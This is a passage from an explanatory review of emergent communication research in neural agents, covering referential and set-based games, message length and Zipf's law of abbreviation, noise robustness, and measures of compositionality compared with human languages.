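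They used entropy to measure how much the speaker's messages for the same concept varied, and mutual information, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely messages and concepts corresponded.

| Pictures | Game | Success, familiar concepts (%) | Success, new concepts (%) | Entropy of messages for a concept | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
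| Shapes | Reference | 97 | 98 | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Shapes | Set reference | 92 | 87 | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Shapes | Concept | 88 | 75 | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 93 | 89 | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set reference | 89 | 78 | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| Birds | Concept | 88 | 73 | 4.1 | 0.26 |

The reference game had the highest success and the least consistent language. Its speaker sent many different messages for red triangles, whereas the concept game's speaker usually sent the same five symbols. The reference speaker's messages may have varied because they described details of each picture, such as where the triangle was.

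Mu and Goodman tested whether the languages were useful beyond their own game by having the players try the other games without further training. Players from the reference game scored 50 per cent on the concept game with shapes, which is chance, and 56 per cent with birds. Players from the set reference game scored 90 per cent with shapes and 75 per cent with birds, although in training they had always seen the same pictures as their partner. They also scored 91 and 85 per cent on the reference game. The reference players may have failed partly because their speaker had never had to summarise several different pictures at once.

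Topographic similarity, a measure of how structured a language is, rose with the number of targets in both set-based games, for shapes and for birds. When there was only one target and one distractor, showing the players different pictures made the language more systematic for birds but not for shapes. This matches the modest effect of different photographs found in 2017, and suggests that asking the speaker to generalise produces general meanings more reliably than changing what the listener sees. *CtD* still uses the set-based game and combines it with the ordinary referential game in a new variant.

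Because the set-based games include "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" as separate concepts, Mu and Goodman could also test whether the message for "red triangle" is built from the messages for "red" and "triangle". They trained a network to combine the messages for separate concepts into a message for the joint concept, then gave the listener the network's messages for new combinations. In the concept game, the listener was right 70 per cent of the time with these messages, compared with 84 per cent with the speaker's own messages and 56 per cent with the message for the most similar concept. The language therefore had some regular way of combining concepts, though often not a readable one. For example, one message for "green triangle" used symbols from "green" but none from "triangle".

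### Saying only what matters

People adjust how specific they are to the objects present. To pick out a circle beside a square, they can say "the circle", but among several circles they may need to say "the red circle". In most referential games the speaker doesn't see the distractors, so it can't adjust in this way and tends to describe all of the target's attributes. Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, gave the speaker a list that marks which of the target's attributes matter.

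Suppose the speaker receives a filled red circle and the list marks only the shape. The listener must find a circle, which may be blue and dotted, among ten distractors. If both shape and colour matter, the listener needs a red circle, and every distractor matches the target on one of these two attributes. A speaker that mentions irrelevant details can mislead its listener. If it says "red" when only the shape matters, the listener may choose a red square over the blue circle.

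The objects had three to five attributes with 4 to 16 values each. Players did very well on all the data sets, and almost as well on new objects when there were many attributes. They found it harder to use a familiar value at a level of generality at which it had never appeared in training, but still succeeded 85 per cent of the time with three attributes of 16 values and 94 per cent with four attributes of eight values. Guessing would succeed about 9 per cent of the time.

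The speakers handled irrelevant attributes in two ways. Sometimes they left them out, by sending a shorter message or repeating a symbol for a relevant attribute. For example, the full description of one object was 5-12-11, and a more general one was 5-12-12. They also used a few symbols mainly in general messages, where the symbols seemed to mean "this attribute doesn't matter", as in "a circle of any colour". In most data sets, one to three symbols accounted for most of these uses. Nothing in the game required such symbols, and the speakers had plenty of other messages to use.

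Ohmer and colleagues also varied the distractors for objects with four attributes, each with eight possible values. Players that trained with distractors very similar to the target did better than those that trained with a mixture of similar and less similar ones. The similar distractors were harder, since every pair scored higher on the mixed ones, whichever kind it had trained with. The effect of training with similar distractors was the opposite with the colour scenes, probably because the players here received clean lists of attributes and didn't have to find objects in a picture.

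The designers told the speaker which attributes mattered. The experiment therefore shows that players can develop words at several levels of generality, but not that they can work out from a scene which level they need.

### Players that perceive differently

In the games so far, speakers and listeners have perceived the world in much the same way. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, gave the players different perceptual biases. The objects were 64 combinations of colour, size and shape, and each player had a vision network trained to classify them. To bias a network towards colour, the researchers changed the target answers during that training. For a small red cube, the network had to give some probability to every other red object as well, so it learned to represent red objects as similar.

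These biases affected how the emergent language grouped the objects and what the messages were about. The language also affected the players' visual representations. When the vision networks could change during the game, players learned to more accurately represent the attributes that the language described, and the partners' representations became more alike.

The two players can also receive different kinds of information about the same object, as in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017), where they could exchange several messages before the listener chose. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, adapted this game so that the speaker received a sound and the listener received pictures. With real recordings, for example, a barking sound might be paired with a picture of a wolf. They also made artificial data with six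 shapes, each with its own sound pattern. For comparison, they trained pairs in which both players received sounds. Each message was a string of zeros and ones.

| Message length (bits) | Success, sound and pictures (%) | Success, sound only (%) | Listener's uncertainty, sound and pictures | Listener's uncertainty, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 36 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 70 | 87 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
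| 10 | 81 | 82 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 83 | 83 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 85 | 87 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Pitzer and Mihai concluded that players with different senses need longer messages. The success rates support this only for five-bit messages. The sound-only pairs did worse with ten bits than with five, which suggests that the results vary by several points between runs. The uncertainty results are more consistent, since the listener that saw pictures had higher uncertainty about its choice at every message length.

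The messages still reflected what the speaker heard. Speakers tended to send similar messages for low-pitched sounds even when the listener saw only pictures, though the pattern was clearer when both players received sounds.

The researchers also took a speaker that had trained with a picture listener and paired it with a sound listener from another pair. They succeeded 9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Success rose to 53 per cent after two passes of further training and 84 per cent after 100, while success with the speaker's original partner fell from 82 to 71 per cent. After 15 passes, the speaker could communicate with both listeners more than 75 per cent of the time. The initial failure may have had little to do with the senses, because pairs that train separately usually invent different codes. Separating the two causes would also require swapping partners between two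 sound-only pairs.

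## How do frequency, cost and noise change message length?

In human languages, common words tend to be short. "The" is the most common word in English, and "refrigerator" is much rarer. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described this pattern, now called Zipf's law of abbreviation. According to *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015), it holds in every language tested.

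Zipf explained the law by least effort. Long words take more work to produce, so speakers save the most effort by shortening the words they use most. If word i makes up a share pᵢ of the words people use and has length lᵢ, the average length of a word in use is Σ pᵢlᵢ. Suppose a language has only two words, one of two letters and one of eight, and speakers use one of them 90 per cent of the time. The average is 2.6 letters if the common word is the short one and 7.4 if it is the long one.

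The law may not need this explanation. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, also produces "words" that obey it, because the short ones come up most often. Researchers can use simulations with neural networks to find out when the law appears. Unequal frequencies can lead to pooling in Lewis's two-state game, and with more objects and longer messages they can also affect message length.

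### Long messages for common objects

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether the law would appear in a reconstruction game. The game had 1,000 objects with no attributes, only an identity. The most common object appeared in 13 per cent of rounds, the second most common appeared half as often, the third a third as often, and so on, roughly as word frequencies fall off in human languages. The speaker ended its message with an end marker, and the program cut messages off at 30 symbols. The players got no reward for short messages.

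The researchers compared the players' messages with the shortest possible code and with random typing. With 40 symbols including the end marker, the shortest code gives the most common object the end marker alone, the next 39 objects one symbol plus the marker, and the remaining 960 objects two symbols plus the marker. The table gives average message lengths, weighted by how often each object appears and counting the end marker.

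| Symbols in the vocabulary | Shortest possible code | Random typing | Trained players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

The players identified more than 99 per cent of the objects, but their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common objects got the longest ones. With vocabularies of up to 40 symbols, the average message was longer than it would have been if the same messages had been assigned to the objects at random. For comparison, the 1,000 most common words average 3.68 letters in English and 3.14 in Arabic. An earlier survey of human and animal communication had found no system that significantly reversed Zipf's law of abbreviation.

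To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues examined the networks before training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages. They behaved like the random typist, and would have obeyed the law even with a small vocabulary if each object had needed its own message. The researchers then gave untrained listeners messages from several codes and measured how far apart the messages were in the listeners' internal representations. The trained speakers' messages were the furthest apart, while human words were close together. They concluded that listeners find long messages easier to tell apart, and that speakers provide them because nothing penalizes speakers for length. In laboratory games, people also prefer longer messages when these take no extra effort.

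This explains why the messages were long better than it explains why the most common objects had the longest ones. Common objects may get the longest messages because the speaker practices them most and so adapts those messages most fully to the listener. Messages were very long even when all objects were equally common, so unequal frequencies didn't cause the overall length.

The researchers next added a cost to the loss, equal to 0.5 times the message length. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average length fell from 29.40 to 7.22 and common objects got shorter messages, though the code was still about twice as long as English. Training also became slower, and fewer runs succeeded. With a large enough cost, the players never learned to communicate.

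### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, used the same objects and frequencies, with 40 symbols and messages of up to 30 symbols. They first tested which symbols in the long messages mattered by replacing one at a time with a random symbol and checking whether the listener's answer changed. Only 3.3 symbols per message mattered on average, all near the end. The test would miss a symbol that repeats what another conveys, but it suggests that most of each message was padding.

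They then changed both players. Their "lazy" speaker pays a cost for length that depends on the players' current success rate a:

cost per symbol = a⁴⁵ / 10

At 90 per cent success, the penalty is about 0.0009 per symbol, so the speaker can freely explore long messages. At 99 per cent it is 0.064, about 70 times as much. The researchers delayed the penalty because standard players began to succeed only once their messages were longer than about 25 symbols.

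An "impatient" listener guesses the object after every symbol, and its loss is the average over all guesses. If a message has ten symbols and only the last one identifies the object, nine of the ten guesses are poor. If the first three symbols identify it, only two are poor. The speaker therefore benefits from putting the identifying information first.

| Code | Average length, all objects weighted equally | Average length, weighted by frequency | Symbols that affect the answer |
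|---|---|---|---|
| Standard players | 29.6 | 29.91 | 3.33 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – |
| Shortest possible code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 |

With both changes, the players' messages were about as long as human words, and common messages were shorter. The messages still ended with some symbols that the listener didn't need.

With an impatient listener and a standard speaker, common objects got shorter messages, but the average length stayed around 20 symbols. This may be partly because the loss is averaged over the listener's guesses, so each extra symbol after the listener has identified the object adds another good guess. With a lazy speaker and a standard listener, messages stayed close to the maximum length. The standard listener relied on the last symbols, so shortening a message made the players fail, and their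 lower success rate removed the length penalty.

Rita and colleagues concluded that efficient messages require changes to both players. This holds for their cost, which disappears when success drops, but the fixed cost in the 2019 experiment shortened messages even with a standard listener, though less reliably and by less.

### Most possible messages are long

Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, proposed another reason for the long messages. They treated the reconstruction game as a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that turns an input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Such a network also pays a penalty when its codes stray from a chosen distribution, called the prior. For an object x, the players would maximise:

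E[ log ρ(x|m) ] − β · D( π(·|x) ‖ P )

Here π is the speaker's policy, ρ is the listener's, P is the prior over messages, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Ueda and Taniguchi showed that the usual training objective amounts to a prior in which every possible message is equally likely. Most of these messages are long. With 40 symbols including the end marker, there are 39 times as many messages of length 30 as of length 29, and about 97 per cent of all messages have the maximum length.

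The entropy bonus favours long messages, because a speaker that spreads its probability over many messages will mostly send long ones. An equal prior doesn't favour them by itself, because it adds the same amount to the objective whichever message the speaker sends.

A fixed cost per symbol corresponds to a prior that makes each message less likely the longer it is. But there are many more long messages than short ones, so the prior favours short lengths only if the cost is above the logarithm of 39, about 3.7. Chaabouni and colleagues got short messages with a cost of 0.5, so the prior can't be the whole explanation. Ueda and Taniguchi offer the prior as an addition to the explanation based on the players' own biases.

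They replaced the fixed prior with one that the listener learns by predicting each symbol from those before it. Training then penalizes the speaker for messages that are hard for the listener to predict, which parallels the difficulty people have processing unexpected words. In a test with 1,000 objects and the same unequal frequencies, common objects tended to get shorter messages, even though nothing explicitly penalized length. Messages were longer with larger vocabularies, probably because an untrained speaker with 40 symbols sends the end marker only one time in 40.

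The learned prior also made messages divide more sensibly into word-like segments. The researchers placed a boundary wherever the next symbol became harder to predict, which is a clue to word boundaries in human languages. With the learned prior, but not with the usual objective, messages had more segments when objects had more attributes, and the language had more distinct segments when each attribute had more possible values.

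### No more information than the task needs

A long message doesn't necessarily carry much information. Given the object frequencies in the 2019 game, identifying an object takes about 7.5 bits on average. In testing, the speaker always sent the same message for the same object, so its messages carried at most 7.5 bits on average, although 30 symbols from a vocabulary of 40 could carry more than 150.

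Kharitonov and colleagues had found that speakers in their game with eight-bit numbers send little more information than the listener lacks. They found the same with pictures of two handwritten digits. They sorted the 100 possible digit pairs into between 2 and 100 classes, and the listener had to name the class. This takes between 1 and 6.6 bits, and the speaker's vocabulary of 1,024 symbols could carry 10. The messages stayed close to the minimum in every version, and the speaker seemed to work out the class and send only that.

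During training, the amount of information a speaker sent moved toward what the task needed, whether it started out too high or too low. The exception was a version in which the listener already knew the whole number. The speaker's messages still carried considerable information, but the listener ignored them, and shuffling them did not change the success rate. The pressure to be simple thus seems to act only when the listener uses the messages.

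The researchers compared this to human vocabularies. Most languages distinguish grandmothers from grandfathers, but few have separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother, because the distinction adds a word and makes communication only slightly more accurate.

Boldt and Mortensen found a looser relationship in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*. Across 411 training runs with randomly chosen settings, players whose messages had higher entropy tended to be more successful, with a correlation of 0.57. But many languages had more entropy than their success required, so Boldt and Mortensen would not call this strict minimisation. Their runs varied many settings at once, whereas Kharitonov and colleagues designed their games to make the minimum easy to calculate.

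### Colour words

Colours vary continuously, so a speaker with only a few words can't identify every colour exactly. A vocabulary is efficient if no other vocabulary that conveys the same amount of information lets the listener recover the intended colour more accurately. Human colour vocabularies are close to efficient in this sense.

Neural players also develop efficient colour vocabularies, as Chaabouni and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2021. However, *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) notes that these vocabularies differed from human ones, and shows that many possible vocabularies are highly efficient without resembling any human language. Efficiency therefore can't be the only reason people divide up colours as they do.

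The same paper combined communication with iterated learning. The resulting vocabularies became efficient and moved closer to human vocabularies than to other efficient ones. Neither process alone produced this result as clearly, nor did requiring each colour word to cover a region without gaps.

*NeLLCom-Lex* studies how word meanings change within a single generation, using agents that start with a human colour vocabulary. The agents' naming closely resembled people's, which is evidence that networks can keep and adapt a human system, but not that they would invent one.

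### Messages through noise

*Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) simulated listeners missing part of a message by giving each symbol a fixed probability of being replaced by a marker meaning "unknown". The speaker was not told which symbols were lost. It described each ImageNet photograph with exactly ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, so it could respond to noise by repeating information but not by lengthening the message.

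The table gives communicative success on new photographs with 1,024 candidates. "Noise" means that each symbol had a 50 per cent chance of being lost.

| Candidates in training | Trained without noise: tested without / with noise (%) | Trained with noise: tested without / with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67 / 3 | 55 / 32 |
| 64 | 93 / 9 | 87 / 57 |
| 256 | 98 / 11 | 98 / 73 |
| 1,024 | 99 / 11 | 99 / 82 |

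Players trained without noise almost always failed when half the symbols were missing. Those trained with noise did far better, and with enough candidates in training they did no worse than the others when every symbol arrived. Messages had plenty of room for repetition, because five of their ten symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 20, can form 3.2 million sequences, more than the number of photographs. Repetition also didn't make messages longer, since their length was fixed. If longer messages had been penalized, the speaker would have had to choose between brevity and reliability.

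The researchers hid a set number of symbols to see how the information was spread across the message. With 4,096 candidates, players trained without noise were right about 75 per cent of the time when one symbol was missing, and players trained with noise did about as well with five missing. For players trained without noise, the first symbol mattered most, and losing it could reduce success by about ten percentage points more than losing any other.

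Training with missing symbols made the players robust only to that kind of noise. When the researchers instead added random numbers to the players' descriptions of the photographs, success was about 70 per cent with 1,024 candidates, whether or not the players had trained with missing symbols.

### Comparing invented languages with human ones

Word length is only one way an emergent language can resemble a human one. *XferBench* (2024), a test by Boldt and Mortensen, measures overall statistical similarity. A small language model trains on 15 million symbols of the emergent language, then on a limited amount of text in each of ten human languages. If the emergent language has patterns like those of human languages, the first stage should help with the second. The score is the model's average error in predicting further text in the human languages, so lower is better.

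The language model has no access to the objects that the messages describe, so a good score shows that the symbols form human-like patterns, but not that they have human-like meanings.

*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* used this score to choose the settings of a simple discrimination game. The search ran more than 1,100 trials in four rounds, each concentrating on the settings that had done best. The best languages came from larger vocabularies, longer messages, bigger networks and more complex objects than researchers normally use. The top one described objects with 11 attributes of six values each, in messages of 16 symbols, with 23 distractors. The paper recommends a vocabulary of about 10,000 symbols, of which the best speakers used about 1,000. Only one of eight earlier systems that the team had surveyed used more than 70.

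The three best languages scored better than all earlier emergent languages and better than Hindi, but they were still well behind the other human languages. Hindi was an unusual case because the test split it into more than twice as many units as equivalent French text. The number of units was fixed, so the model received less Hindi content.

Entropy was the best predictor found for the score. Languages with more varied symbols tended to have lower error, with a correlation of −0.57, so entropy accounts for about a third of the variation in scores. The correlation with communicative success was weaker, at −0.40. Languages with low entropy always scored poorly, but high entropy didn't guarantee a good score. Searching for the highest entropy instead, which takes seconds to compute, produced good languages, but they were clearly worse than those from the direct search.

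This fits Kharitonov and colleagues' result, which implies that a simple game will produce a low-entropy language that therefore scores poorly.

The best languages still differed from human ones in how often they used each symbol. In human languages, a few words are very common and many are rare. In the emergent languages, many symbols were about equally common and the rest almost never appeared. This was expected, because all the objects in the game were equally common. The speakers could also end their messages early, but they always used the maximum length. The search did not penalize length or vary how often objects appeared.

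## When do messages become compositional?

In a compositional language, each part of a message carries part of the meaning. Communicative success alone gives players no reason to develop one, because they can win just as many games with an arbitrary code. The table shows three languages for the same four objects, with their scores on three measures of compositionality. Languages 1 and 2 are the two used earlier to illustrate topographic similarity.

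| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa | ac |
| Red square | ab | bb | da |
| Blue circle | ba | ab | cb |
| Blue square | bb | ba | bd |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | undefined |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

All three languages allow perfect success. Language 1 gives the colour first and then the shape. In language 3, a means red, b blue, c circle and d square, and the order doesn't matter. Language 2 assigns messages arbitrarily, although with so few objects some pattern is hard to avoid. Its first symbol happens to give the shape, but its second symbol means nothing on its own.

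Chaabouni and colleagues introduced the two disentanglement measures in 2020, in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in a message conveys a single attribute. For the symbol sⱼ in position j, let a₁ be the attribute about which it conveys the most mutual information and a₂ the runner-up. With L positions, and H for entropy:

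posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

In language 2, the first symbol conveys one bit about the shape and none about the colour, so it scores 1. The second symbol conveys nothing about either attribute by itself, so it scores 0, and the average is 0.5. Language 3 scores 0 because the symbol in either position identifies the whole object, and so conveys as much about colour as about shape.

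Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula, but replaces the symbol in each position with the number of times each symbol appears anywhere in the message. Language 3 now gets the full score. Language 1 gets 0, because a means "red" in the first position and "circle" in the second, so the number of a's is equally informative about color and shape. Topographic similarity can't score language 3, since any two of its messages are equally far apart.

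### Limits on vocabulary and memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for conditions that would rule out arbitrary codes. In their game, the answerer sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, giving 64 objects. The questioner has to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, but the answerer doesn't know which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the two values.

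In all three versions, the players trained on 80 per cent of the objects and learned to win every game with those objects. The table gives their success rate on the remaining objects, where guessing would get both attributes right about 6 per cent of the time.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right (%) | At least one right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
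| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4 | 94.9 |

In the first version, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols, such as 14 and then 31 for a filled red triangle, so the players had no code for objects they hadn't seen.

In the second version, the questioner used its first symbol to name the pair of attributes it wanted, and the answerer used its two symbols together to name one of the 16 combinations of values, so the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. The agents did this even though the vocabulary offered one question for each attribute and one answer for each value, which seems the natural choice.

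In the third version, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Each question now asked for one attribute, and each answer to it had a fixed meaning. For example, 1 always meant blue after the question about colour.

These limits leave the players almost no alternative to a compositional code. Suppose the questioner always asks the same two questions for the same task. Two answers from a vocabulary of four make 16 combinations, as many as the task's two attributes have, so neither answer can depend on the third attribute. The three question symbols form three pairs, one for each pair of attributes, so each question is used in two tasks. If a question is used for both the colour and shape task and the shape and style task, its answer can depend only on shape. The compositional code is then the only one that lets the players win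 every game.

The third version changed both the vocabulary and the memory, but the same counting suggests that the small vocabulary alone would not have been enough. An answerer that remembered the first round could have matched its 16 two-symbol answers to the 16 combinations in any way. The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with 78 questions, six for each of 13 objects.

In their review *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) write that compositionality clearly requires a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings. Other limits don't always help. Denamganaï and Walker found that longer messages improved both topographic similarity and success on new objects, whereas larger vocabularies harmed both. Cinjon Resnick and colleagues expected very large networks to memorise their objects instead of developing a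 compositional language, but according to Bailey and colleagues, Resnick's team found a minimum network size and no maximum.

### New objects without compositional messages

Researchers have often valued compositional languages because such languages should let players describe new combinations of familiar attributes. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this in a reconstruction game whose objects had two to four attributes with up to 100 values each. The players trained on 90 per cent of the possible objects.

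Success on new objects depended heavily on the size of the world. With two attributes of ten values each, which makes 100 possible objects, the players got none of the new objects right. With 100 values each, they got nearly all of them right. To separate the effect of the number of objects from that of their variety, the researchers sampled 10,000 objects from worlds of different sizes and trained the players on 90 per cent of each sample.

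| Values per attribute | Share of possible objects in the sample (%) | Partners each value had in training, on average | Success on new objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 92.7 |
| 140 | 51 | 64 | 66.7 |
| 200 | 25 | 45 | 22.8 |

A player that has seen red paired with almost every shape has good evidence that colour and shape vary separately. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that players in earlier studies, including Kottur's, might have failed on new objects partly because those studies used very few objects.

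They then checked whether more compositional languages did better on new objects. They tried 141 combinations of world size, vocabulary and message length, usually with ten runs each. Success on new objects correlated significantly with at least one of the three measures in only four combinations, about as many as chance alone would produce with three tests per combination at the 1 per cent level. With ten runs, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at that level, so the experiment could easily have missed weaker correlations.

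The individual languages are better evidence. In one setting, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 among languages with more than 98 per cent success on new objects. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed two such languages with three-symbol messages by shuffling the symbols in some positions across messages. In the one that scored 0.70, the third symbol alone let the listener name the first attribute 89 per cent of the time, and the second symbol alone let it name the second attribute 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities. In the one that scored 0.05, no single symbol let the listener name either attribute more than 8 per cent of the time. Both languages still worked on more than 99 per cent of new objects.

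Of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 per cent had more than 80 per cent success on new objects, compared with only 11 per cent of those with topographic similarity above 0.5. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that positional compositionality is sufficient but not necessary for success on new objects.

New listeners learned the more compositional languages more easily. When the researchers paired them with frozen speakers whose original listeners had done well on new objects, all three measures correlated at about 0.87 with how fast the new listeners learned and at about 0.80 with their success on new objects. The advantage was smaller for listeners with a different design and mostly disappeared when messages had 12 symbols.

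### Compositional for which task?

In these games, the researchers had to wait for compositional languages to emerge. Kharitonov and Baroni, whose work was behind the earlier example of sums and differences, instead removed the speaker and wrote two languages themselves. Each object was a pair of numbers from 1 to 31. In the first language, the two symbols were the two numbers. In the second, they were the difference and the sum of the numbers, wrapped around to stay between 1 and 31. The object (3, 5) was "3 5" in the first language and "29 8" in the second. Both languages give every object its own message, but in the second the listener needs both symbols to work out either number.

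The listeners were trained on four fifths of the objects and tested on the rest. The table gives the percentage of test objects they got right.

| What the symbols give | Listener must give the two numbers | Listener must give the difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | 97 | 6 |
| The difference and sum | 8 | 97 |

Listeners needed about five passes through the data when the language matched the task and about 20 when it didn't. In a third task, which required other sums of the two numbers, listeners failed on new objects with both languages. Kharitonov and Baroni suggested that researchers aim directly for languages that generalise and are easy to learn, and perhaps drop compositionality as a goal.

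The experiment shows that a language is compositional only relative to some way of dividing up the world, but it doesn't show that all divisions are equally useful. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept the result but argue that the same features of the world matter in many tasks. A word for water is more useful than a word for "water and the wind is blowing", so most languages have the first and not the second. A speaker that faces many tasks would benefit from naming the features those tasks share.

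Auersperger and Pecina also thought the tests on new objects had been too easy, because players who have seen each value paired with 90 others can succeed without separating the attributes. They repeated the game with two attributes of 100 values, but let one value, 0, appear in only three training objects. The players then had to communicate about the other 196 objects that contain a 0.

| Players | Ordinary new objects (%) | New objects with a 0 (%) | Positional disentanglement | Topographic similarity |
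|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 91 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Networks with modified attention | 98 | 42 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Attention lets a network refer back to parts of its input, and this design had worked on similar problems. Runs succeeded on the harder objects only when their languages had high positional disentanglement or high topographic similarity, and some runs with compositional languages still failed. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for success, the opposite of the conclusion from 2020.

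The two conclusions concern different tests, so both could be right. An irregular code may work for values that the players have seen in many combinations, but a listener that has seen a value only in combination with 0 and 1 needs to know which symbol stands for it. The evidence that compositional messages are necessary is limited, because every success came from the modified design, which may have produced both the compositional messages and the success on new objects.

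Auersperger and Pecina also wrote a fully compositional language and taught it to a standard listener, which got only 44 per cent of the harder objects right, while the modified listener got all of them right. The standard players may have failed partly because standard networks don't fully use the structure of a compositional language and so gain little from it in the game.

### Overtrained listeners

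Rita and colleagues identified the problem of overtrained listeners, which could hide a link between compositionality and generalisation in two ways. An overtrained listener can fail on new objects even when the language is regular, because it never learned the rule. It also gives the speaker little reason to use a regular language, so researchers have few compositional languages to compare.

Their own experiments support this, because success on new objects and topographic similarity rose together as listeners memorised less. The 2020 results with new listeners also support it. Success on new objects had no clear link to compositionality when the original listener interpreted the messages, but a strong one when a new listener did.

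Overtraining can't be the whole explanation. In the largest worlds tested in 2020, the original listeners correctly interpreted messages about nearly all new objects, whether the language was irregular or fairly regular, so they hadn't merely memorised their examples. Rita and colleagues' players trained on a far smaller share of the possible objects, and memorising does more harm when most objects are new.

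It may also explain why Denamganaï and Walker found no correlation between topographic similarity and success on new objects in a discrimination game with computer-generated pictures of hearts. Their largest training set had only 960 pictures, and the players saw each one at least 500 times on average. Denamganaï and Walker didn't vary the listener's training, so this explanation remains a guess.

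### Photographs and the choice of measure

With photographs, Rita and colleagues improved success on new pictures by stopping the listener's training early, but topographic similarity hardly changed. The listener's training therefore matters with photographs too, but the result doesn't show that early stopping helps by making the language compositional.

Bailey and colleagues suspect that the measure is flawed. For photographs, researchers usually take the distances between objects from a separate vision network, but Bouchacourt and Baroni found that players' own representations drift away from such input. A speaker could therefore send similar messages for pictures it treats as similar and still get a low score. Bailey and colleagues prefer to measure distances between the players' own representations, as one group has done. A high score would then show that the speaker is consistent by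 its own standards, but not that it describes properties people recognise.

Other measures mostly need a list of the attributes in advance, which photographs don't come with:

- Context independence asks whether each attribute value has its own symbol. For each value, it multiplies the probability of the symbol given the value by the probability of the value given the symbol, and averages the results. Synonyms and ambiguous symbols both lower it.
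- Residual entropy assigns each position in the message to one attribute, in the best possible way, and measures how much uncertainty about each attribute remains. It is 0 for language 1 and 0.5 for language 2.
- Tree reconstruction error measures how closely one can reproduce the real messages by combining a fixed representation of each attribute value according to a rule.

In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020), Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi compared measures of compositionality on constructed languages. Only tree reconstruction error distinguished every kind of compositional language from the non-compositional ones. But it requires the most prior knowledge, because researchers have to specify both the attributes and the order in which they combine.

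Of the 35 main studies in the 2026 review, 26 used topographic similarity and 26 used success on new objects. Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field settle on these two measures, but with new versions of topographic similarity that allow for synonyms and free word order. For example, if one measures the distance between two messages by the symbols they share, in any order, the topographic similarity of Language 3 goes from undefined to 1.

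They also warn that most of the results come from small networks and simple objects. Most of the speakers they checked had fewer than 6 million weights, and researchers have rarely tested the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### People and networks as learners

People find compositional languages easier to learn. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) tested whether the same holds for neural networks. They used ten small languages that groups of people had invented in a laboratory to describe four shapes moving in different directions. In the least structured languages, related scenes had unrelated names, such as "kuim" and "goom". In the most structured ones, the names of related scenes shared parts, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui". The languages' topographic similarity ranged from 0.09 to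 0.85.

An earlier study had taught each language to ten people. Galke and colleagues taught each one to 100 recurrent networks that began with no language, using the same 23 examples and the same kinds of exercise. They also gave the examples to the language model GPT-3.5 in its prompt. All the learners then had to name scenes they hadn't seen.

People, the recurrent networks and GPT-3.5 all named new scenes more systematically when the language was more structured. More structure also made the networks' names more like people's. For one new scene in a fairly structured language, most people and GPT-3.5 wrote "muif-i", while a recurrent network wrote "muif-a". The recurrent networks eventually memorised even the irregular languages well, so the advantage of structure shrank with training for familiar scenes, though it grew for new ones.

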